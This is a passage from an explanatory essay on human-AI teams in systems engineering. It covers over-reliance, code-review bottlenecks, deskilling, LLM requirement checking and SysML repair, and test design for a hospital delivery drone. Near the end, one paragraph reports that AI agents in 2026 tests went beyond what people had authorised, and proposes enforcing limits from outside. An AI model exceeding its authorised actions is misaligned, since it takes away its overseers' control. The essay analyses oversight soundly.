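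Help from the AI removed much of this opportunity. Without help, people correctly answered 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. When they saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and with reasons, this fell to 20.6%. On questions that Sonnet got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points.

People's own answers would have corrected 36.7% of Sonnet's errors and spoiled 23.7% of its right answers, so the formula gives an accuracy of 62.5%. With help, they corrected 20.6% and spoiled 16.4%, which gives 61.7%. They agreed with Sonnet more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. An average score can hide this over-reliance. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not establish that the help caused the difference.

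Over-reliance can also increase the errors that matter most. People recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without help but only 81.2% when they saw candidate answers from Sonnet, although they got better at recognising safe plans. A hospital flight dispatcher whose judgement changed in this way would delay fewer safe flights but let more unsafe ones go ahead.

Shared errors limit any team, however well it works together. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to Sonnet's, at least one of them would have been right on 87% of the items. The actual figure was 78%, because people often get the same questions wrong as a model does. A second AI is an even worse check, because the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini were more closely related to each other than either model's were to people's. People therefore have some value as reviewers even when they are no more accurate than another model.

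### More code and not enough reviewers

Studies of software development test this on real work, and their results have changed quickly. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers list 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the programmers had expected it to make them faster.

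METR (2026) described a follow-up that began in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by 18% among the ten programmers who had taken part in the earlier study, and by 4% among the newcomers. Both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true gain was larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

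METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that recent models materially speed up programmers. That is plausible, but part of the evidence is programmers' own reports, and programmers in the first trial misjudged their speed. METR's trials also had no condition in which AI worked alone, so they test whether AI amplifies programmers' work but not whether the two together do better than either alone.

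Programmers who write code faster make more work for the people who review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. The company measured output by counting pull requests, sets of code changes submitted for review. By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The researchers attribute an increase of roughly 1.5 times to AI, though some of their other estimates are much lower.

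The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. In trying to amplify its programmers, the company replaced much of its human reviewing.

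Code quality did not obviously suffer. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and He and colleagues found no sign of extra repairs soon after AI-written changes. But these measures miss faults that take months to appear and code that becomes hard to maintain. If quality does prove unaffected, the human reviews that disappeared may have contributed little.

Evidence from other projects also suggests that reviewers are struggling. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, developers closed most pull requests made by a person with AI without explicit review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code took people 11.8% more rounds to review. He et al. found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance.

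The gains shrink further on the way to a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and manage code. AI tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, but the number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases by 30%. Four large app marketplaces mostly gained new apps faster than before, but total use of new apps didn't increase.

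Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the figure for releases excludes the most autonomous tools, agents that work unsupervised, because they can't release software. The lack of extra use could mean that the additional apps are poor or that people need more time to find the good ones.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage, which means that more of one can do little to make up for a shortage of the other. If both count equally, output at that stage is

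(½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *x* is the supply of AI-written code and *h* is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%, because the same people still have to test and approve it. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the ceiling exists whatever the weights are.

Economists call such inputs complements. Human work at the bottleneck becomes more valuable, although the team wouldn't necessarily beat an AI working alone. The higher value also gives a company a strong reason to automate that work next, as the company in He and colleagues' study did. Engineers who use AI to write requirements or test plans will face the same choice about whether to automate the reading if someone has to read them all.

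### Losing the skill to review

A reviewer can catch errors only while she remembers how to do the job. Suppose the dispatcher in the earlier example stops planning flights herself, and after some years corrects only 30% of the software's errors instead of 60%. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, the team's accuracy falls from 81% to 72%, which is below the 80% she used to achieve alone.

There is some evidence that doctors get worse at working without AI after they start using it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, so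 differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the drop.

Most experiments on teams are too short to detect such a loss, and Vaccaro and colleagues say that their averages don't show how working with AI affects learning or the retention of skills. A team that does well in a one-hour trial may therefore do worse after five years. The loss matters little if the AI is always available and nearly always right, but it matters a great deal if a person has to take over when the AI fails. A dispatcher in that position needs regular practice without the software, and a hospital that wants her as a safeguard has to pay for that practice.

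### Designs that have helped

Dividing the work between people and AI seems to do better than having both make the same decision. In *AutoAnalysis*, teams in which people and AI handled different parts of the task did better relative to both people alone and the better of the two working alone. This fits Licklider's idea of partnership, but it is only a correlation, and the researchers who divided the work may have picked tasks that divide easily. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, splitting a question into parts and giving people the parts the AI was unsure about raised accuracy by 25 points on long documents. It made no difference to detecting deception, perhaps because a lie shows up in the whole conversation rather than in any one part.

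Another approach is for the person and the AI to form separate opinions before comparing them. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested this with 70 doctors and a customised version of GPT-4, which gave its own diagnosis, compared it with the doctor's, and listed where they agreed and disagreed. Doctors scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% without AI. This benefit was much larger than Goh and colleagues had found with the same kind of cases. GPT-4 alone had the highest average, at 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures), but the differences between it and the doctors using it could be due to chance.

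To keep the AI in that trial independent, its designers told it to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that the answers influenced it anyway. A safer design would withhold the doctor's opinion until the AI had finished, just as a hospital might keep a second radiologist from seeing the first one's report.

Better decisions can also take longer. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients' treatment. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about 119 seconds per case. That would add about an hour to the day of a doctor who sees 30 patients.

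Asking for human review only when the AI is likely to be wrong would save time and avoid changing right answers to wrong ones, but it is hard to know when the AI is likely to be wrong. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and types of assistance. Even with the best rule for each combination, results averaged 0.3 points worse than always using the better source. Engineers may do better where they have an outside sign of trouble, such as conflicting readings from a drone's sensors.

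At least one recent human-AI team did show complementarity. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order with help from a language model and a conventional planning algorithm. The team scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, the person with the algorithm and the language model with the algorithm. The difference between participants is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the experiment used only three demand scenarios, so it is unclear how far the result extends to other warehouses.

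### Chess teams

Chess was long the favourite example of people and machines doing better together. After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted a form of the game in which each player could consult a computer. In 2005 an online tournament admitted any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had chess programs. By Kasparov's account, a strong player with a weak laptop could also beat Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer playing alone. He concluded that a good way of working with the machine mattered more than the strength of the player or the machine.

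That advantage has probably almost disappeared. Chess programs are now so much stronger than any grandmaster that a person who overrides one is nearly always making a mistake, as in the bottom row of the table. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs, most games between leading players now end in draws. We would expect this if the programs supply nearly all the strength, but it isn't proof, because chess may be a draw when both sides play almost perfectly. A person may still add a little by choosing which programs to run and which positions to examine for longer.

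The 2005 tournament took place eight years after a machine beat the world champion. People could still improve a machine's play for some time after machines had overtaken them, as the formula allows. That advantage didn't last in chess, so an engineer who designs a team around a similar one should test regularly whether the person still improves the result.

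## What systems engineers can specify, test and delegate

A chess team can tell whether its human member still helps by counting wins. Engineers who add AI to a hospital's drone service, or to their own office, first have to define success and then find a way to test for it. How much they can safely delegate to a machine depends largely on how well they can do both.

### What AI does in systems engineering now

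At INCOSE's symposium in July 2025, McDermott and colleagues said the field was still mostly building prototypes. They thought language models were good at sorting and translating text, repeating a task many times and finding patterns, and were getting better at synthesis and at writing engineering documents. They considered several uses ready, including drafting requirements and checking them against one another, suggesting alternative designs and helping testers invent new tests. They also said that most human tasks in defence procurement need judgement about what matters most as well. By then, INCOSE's AI working group had finished a primer on AI systems, which it expected to release by the end of 2025 after outside review.

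In *Advancing systems engineering with artificial intelligence*, Poulsen, Guertler and colleagues (2025) sorted 33 papers by the stages of the V-model, which diagrams a project as a V, running down from requirements to the design of parts, then up through integration, verification and validation. Requirements came up in 22 of the papers and system architecture in 17, but integration and verification in only 8 and validation in 7. These counts, from a search that ended in November 2024, show where researchers have looked, which may differ from where AI works best. Poulsen and colleagues also found that scarce training data, distrust of unexplained outputs and technical faults such as invented facts were holding back adoption.

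### Documents that look right

A document can look expert and still mislead the people who build from it. Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Trust at Your Own Peril*, using the planning documents for Bulldog, an imaginary military robot vehicle that staff at the US Defense Acquisition University devised for teaching. They cut the documents into 52 short passages and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and an early Claude model to write each passage from a description of the vehicle.

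MAUVE, a program that scores the similarity of texts from 0 to 1, compared the results with the experts' text. Two sets of prompts scored almost exactly 0. The third set, which differed mainly in telling the model how long each answer should be, scored between 0.91 and 0.99. Specifying the length can't have made bad engineering good, so the high scores show only that the texts had become alike in style.

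The researchers then read the closest match, which was Claude's, and found serious errors of three kinds:

- **Requirements that came too early.** The document was supposed to describe what the army needed and leave precise figures for later analysis. Over half of the answers to 35 such prompts contained firm "shall" statements with nothing to support them, such as operation from −20 to +60 °C.
- **Invented estimates.** The model set a limit of $383 million for the cost of one vehicle, while the experts had set $0.6 million. It then allowed $25 million for buying and maintaining the whole fleet over about five years, so one vehicle could cost 15 times as much as all of them.
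- **Promises that nobody could test.** The experts asked for a better than 95% chance of detecting a mine. The model wanted the vehicle to protect people and property from terrorism, natural disasters and disease as well.

Some of these examples are less serious than others. The experts' own text contains "shall" statements, and the model gave the temperature range in response to a vague prompt for an "environmental" attribute, which the experts had taken to mean environmental law. The invented prices are harder to excuse, because the model had no cost data and its output didn't disclose this. Topcu and colleagues note that novice engineers make the same kinds of mistake, and that by the time the paper came out, newer models had replaced the ones they tested.

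### Checking requirements

Topcu's group has since tested newer models as checkers instead of authors. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models sets of requirements in which experts had identified the faults, and ran each test 100 times. The best Anthropic model found a median of 47% of the faults and raised false alarms in 11% of cases. The models almost always missed requirements that were unnecessary or that misstated the real need, and newer models weren't reliably better than older ones.

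If a project has 1,000 points to check, 200 of them faulty, and the 11% is a share of the sound ones, the model would find 94 faults, miss 106 and raise 88 false alarms. For an engineer who read only the flagged points, almost half the points she read would be false alarms, and she would never see most of the faults. The missed faults would also cost more to fix later. Shefa and colleagues cite estimates that correcting an error costs about 8 times as much during design as during requirements work, 100 times as much during integration and testing, and over 1,500 times as much once the system is in use.

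Better instructions help. For Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026), in *MARQ*, the researchers wrote down how the experts applied each quality criterion and gave these rules to three models along with the project documents. The test consisted of 13 NASA requirements for a small robotic device on the International Space Station. They scored the models by F1, which combines recall (R), the share of real faults that a checker finds, with precision (P), the share of its alarms that are correct:

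F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The rules increased the median score from 0.55 to 0.80 for Claude Opus 5 and from 0.52 to 0.62 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also raised more false alarms. Gemma 3 12B, a small model that a company can run on its own computers, improved from 0.18 to 0.53, about what the two large models scored without the rules.

This modestly supports the idea behind Cyc, that experts can put much of their judgement into words. But the rules came from the same panel that identified the faults in the 13 requirements, so the models may partly have learned that panel's habits.

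*DeepQuali* (Trendowicz, Seifert and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from the older GPT-4o. Experts at two small companies largely agreed with the model's ratings of user stories, which are short descriptions of what someone wants from software. Judging these stories takes less knowledge of physics and hardware than judging requirements for a space station. Agreeing with the faults on a list is also easier than noticing the ones it leaves out.

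### Drawing and repairing system models

Many engineers keep a design in a linked computer model, often written in SysML, a standard language for describing a system's requirements, parts and behaviour. If someone adds a second battery to the hospital's drone, several diagrams have to change together.

LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement*, had four language models turn written descriptions into SysML. An industrial checking program accepted 51% of the 604 first attempts. When the researchers sent its error messages back to the language models, 84% passed after one round of repairs and all 604 within seven. The checker tests whether names, types and connections fit together. It can't check whether the result describes the system the customer wants, and the researchers didn't test that.

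Language models can repair a diagram so that it displays without making it correct. In *A Validated Dataset and Benchmark for Coherent Multi-Diagram SysML Models*, Aryashad and Jin (2026) damaged one of five linked diagrams and asked three versions of GPT-5.6 to repair it. The models fixed at least 98% of the errors that stopped a diagram from displaying, but only 48% to 64% of the errors in meaning. They restored a deleted requirement 8% or 9% of the time. In one case, the missing requirement was the supply voltage for a car's anti-lock brakes, and the strongest model reversed a correct arrow elsewhere instead of restoring it.

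A repair counts as correct only if it exactly restores the original, so the scoring may have rejected some sensible repairs. But the models had similar trouble with updates. They applied a new name across all the diagrams almost perfectly, but their F1 scores for adding a new part were only about 40% to 43%. Aryashad and Jin suggest that missing information is hard to repair because there is no incorrect statement to edit.

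A model can also display correctly but behave badly. *SimuVerity* (2026) has 101 tasks in which AI agents build models in Simulink, a program for simulating machines and their controls. The models must run and meet engineering requirements. The best of six agent systems scored 42.86 overall.

In these studies, AI does best on tasks where a program can check the result immediately, and worst on tasks that require knowing what the system is for. Engineers can delegate SysML formatting today, but they still have to look for missing requirements themselves, because no program can yet find them reliably.

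### Why "has common sense" fails as a requirement

The hospital might try to cover everything its engineers forgot by adding the requirement "The drone shall have common sense." It expresses a real need, so it meets INCOSE's criterion that a requirement be necessary, but it fails most of the others. A requirement must have only one interpretation, but one reader will think of children on landing pads while another thinks of cardboard in the rain. It must state a single capability, but common sense covers thousands. It must also be verifiable, but no tester could say when the drone had passed.

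Adding a test score to the requirement would make it verifiable but not useful. An examiner could check in a day that "the drone's software shall score at least 84% on SimpleBench", but a drone that passed a written quiz might still land on a child. Even software with a perfect score may fail to apply what it knows in use. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, began to fail the car wash question once its instructions got longer.

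Engineers can instead work out what common sense would have to do for this drone in this job, and specify that. They begin with the conditions in which the drone may fly. For example, they might allow it to fly only between the hospital and six surveyed clinics, in daylight, in wind of up to 12 metres per second, with at least 3 km of visibility and no ice. In any other conditions, the samples go by van. The engineers then have to make sure that the drone stays on the ground when it snows, but they don't have to predict how it would handle snow.

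Next they list the hazards. For each one they choose something the drone can measure, a limit, and a safe fallback for when the drone reaches that limit.

| Hazard | Limit that the drone monitors | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is on the landing pad | An object over 20 cm tall within 5 m of the centre, or no clear view of the pad | Stop descending, then go to the reserve pad after 60 seconds |
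| The wind is stronger than forecast | More than 12 m/s for 10 seconds | Land at the nearest surveyed site |
| The drone has lost its position | Satellite and camera positions differ by 3 m | Navigate by camera to the nearest surveyed site |
| The battery is running low | Only enough charge to reach the reserve pad with a margin | Go to the reserve pad at once |
| The radio link fails | No message for 10 seconds | Fly home |

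One of the resulting requirements might read: "Below 30 metres, the aircraft shall stop descending within 1 second of detecting an object more than 20 cm tall within 5 metres of the pad's centre." A tester can check this with boxes and dummies. The drone doesn't have to recognise a child or know what a wedding is. But it will also turn away from a suitcase, so some samples will arrive late unnecessarily.

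The requirement also has a gap, because a small child lying down may be less than 20 cm tall. The drone could meet the requirement and still hurt her. Common sense is still needed, but much of it now has to come from the people who write and review the requirements, who can spend weeks thinking about them.

Finally, a named person approves exceptions. The roster for each shift might name one dispatcher who can send an urgent sample in wind of up to 14 metres per second, so the engineers have to test the drone at that speed too. She is not allowed to switch off the pad check. The rules must also cover what happens if she doesn't answer. A rover on Mars can often stop and wait for instructions, but a drone in the air is using up its battery. If the battery lasts 25 minutes, the trip takes 18 and the reserve pad is 4 minutes away, the drone can wait at most 3 minutes for her answer, and that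 leaves no margin.

### How many test flights

Engineers also have to check whether they have set the limits in the right place. McDermott and colleagues describe a learned controller that guides a vehicle from an altitude of 30 km down to 3 km. It performed well, but its users couldn't tell under what conditions it would work. Researchers therefore tested it on cases spread systematically over the range of conditions, and used another method to estimate how speed and altitude each influenced its decisions. The same approach could show whether the drone's landings begin to go wrong at 11 metres per second or at 16.

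Showing that failures are rare takes far more tests. Suppose the engineers want to claim that the drone fails dangerously on fewer than 1 in 10,000 flights. If the true failure rate is *p* and the flights are independent, the chance of *n* flights without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, they need enough flights to bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

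| Claim about the failure rate | Flights needed, with no failures | Time at 240 flights a day |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | Just over a day |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 12.5 days |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 125 days |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 34 years |

If one test fails, the number of tests needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 rises to about 47,000. If the engineers retrain the controller to correct the fault, they have in principle a new system and must start counting again. LaVoie and colleagues apply the same formula to their 604 successes and conclude that the failure rate is below about 0.5%, but only for descriptions like the ones they tested.

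The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose engineers test 300 different situations 100 times each. If the controller always succeeds or always fails in a given situation, the repeats add no information, so the engineers have only 300 independent trials instead of 30,000 and can claim only a failure rate below 1 in 100. Claude's errors on BrainBench clustered in a similar way.

The trials must also be representative, so engineers must draw them from the same mix of situations the drone will meet in service. They can't do this for open-ended use because the mix isn't settled. Staff find new uses for the drone, people on the ground react to it, and conditions that were rare last year become common. Suppose 1% of real flights involve situations the test programme left out, and the drone fails in 5% of those. It will fail on at least 1 flight in 2,000, five times the claimed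 limit, even though it passed all 30,000 tests.

Stating the operating conditions partly restores the assumption. Engineers can sample daylight flights to six surveyed clinics, but they can't draw a representative sample of "any task a hospital might have". This is a reason to limit where a system may act, but the software itself can still be general. Engineers could test a general model that flew only those routes just as they would test a specialised one.

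Knowing the hazards also lets engineers test with fewer trials. Suppose someone is on the pad in 1 of every 1,000 landings, and the hospital wants fewer than one landing in a million to go wrong for that reason. Showing this with ordinary flights would take 34 years. If the engineers instead stage landings with dummies on the pad, they need only show that the drone fails to stop in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them, which takes about 3,000 trials. The result is reliable only if they estimate accurately how often people stand on the pad and use a wide enough variety of dummies. Simulation can add millions of trials, but none will include a hazard its makers forgot, such as kite strings.

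### When approval by a person adds safety

The dispatcher is part of the system, so engineers can specify and test her contribution too. If the software proposes a dangerous flight once in every 2,000 and she stops 80% of these, dangerous flights go ahead once in 10,000. If she stops only 10%, they go ahead about once in 2,200, so her review adds little protection even though her name is on the form. The hospital can estimate the share she stops by adding plans known to be dangerous to her queue, with a lock that prevents them from being flown, and counting how many she refuses.

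The number of dangerous flights she stops depends partly on how many sound plans she has to read. At 240 flights a shift, a dangerous one comes up about once every eight shifts. After approving nearly 2,000 sound plans in a row, she is likely to approve the dangerous one too, given how readily people in experiments came to rely on AI. If the automatic limits send her only the 1% of flights that need an exception, she has two or three a shift and can spend ten minutes on each. But then she never sees a dangerous flight that looks normal, so the limits have to catch it.

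She also needs information that the software lacks, such as a phone call telling her there is a fair in the landing field. If she has neither this information nor the time and freedom to refuse, her approval only determines who is blamed.

Responsibility for an accident should fall on the people who could have prevented it. The dispatcher is responsible for sending a sample in strong wind, because she knew about the wind and could have refused. But she can't reasonably be blamed for a sensor limit that misses a child lying down. The engineer who approved the 20 cm figure and the manager who decided how much testing to pay for could each have prevented that, so the hospital should record their names as well.

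Requiring approval also achieves nothing if the software can act without it. In several tests in 2026, AI agents went beyond what people had authorised. Engineers should therefore enforce an agent's limits from outside, for example by withholding the password to the system that releases flights, rather than rely on instructions alone.

A general model can be useful before anyone knows how to certify its common sense, provided that it can veto actions but not approve them. Suppose such a model monitors the landing camera and can stop a descent. It might detect the child lying down, or recognize that the people around the pad are waving the drone away. If it misses them, the ordinary pad check still operates. Wrongly stopping 2% of landings would divert about five samples a day, some of them urgent, but the hospital could measure the rate of wrongful diversions within a few weeks, without needing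 30,000 flights.

### Comparing whole systems

Supporters of more capable AI can object that people and simpler machines don't have to meet this standard. Van drivers crash, tired dispatchers misread maps, and a simple autopilot will follow a faulty compass into a hillside, yet no hospital makes a new driver complete 30,000 test trips.

A short driving test is enough for people because those who have the abilities it tests usually have the others that driving requires. This isn't reliably true of AI systems, so there is reason to test them more thoroughly. A particular system could eventually earn similar trust through a long service record, but only in the conditions that the record covers.

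The objection is right, though, that the hospital should compare whole systems rather than require the drone to be perfect. Suppose vans average 2 serious accidents per 100,000 deliveries, rising to 6 in bad weather, while drones flying within their limits average 0.5. If bad weather sends 5% of the samples back to the vans, the combined service has 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 6, or about 0.8 accidents per 100,000. That is much better than vans alone, but worse than the drones' own rate because vans still make the most dangerous trips. A full comparison would also count the patients harmed by late results and the new risk to people under the flight path.

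Studies of AI in engineering need the same kind of comparison. The experts who identified the faults in the NASA requirements first worked separately and then settled their disagreements, so the models were measured against a panel's agreed view. A project that uses AI usually has one busy engineer rather than a panel. If she finds 60% of the faults and the model finds 47%, together they would find about 79%, as long as they miss faults independently. The gain shrinks if both tend to miss the same faults, and it could disappear if she reads less carefully because the software has already checked the document.
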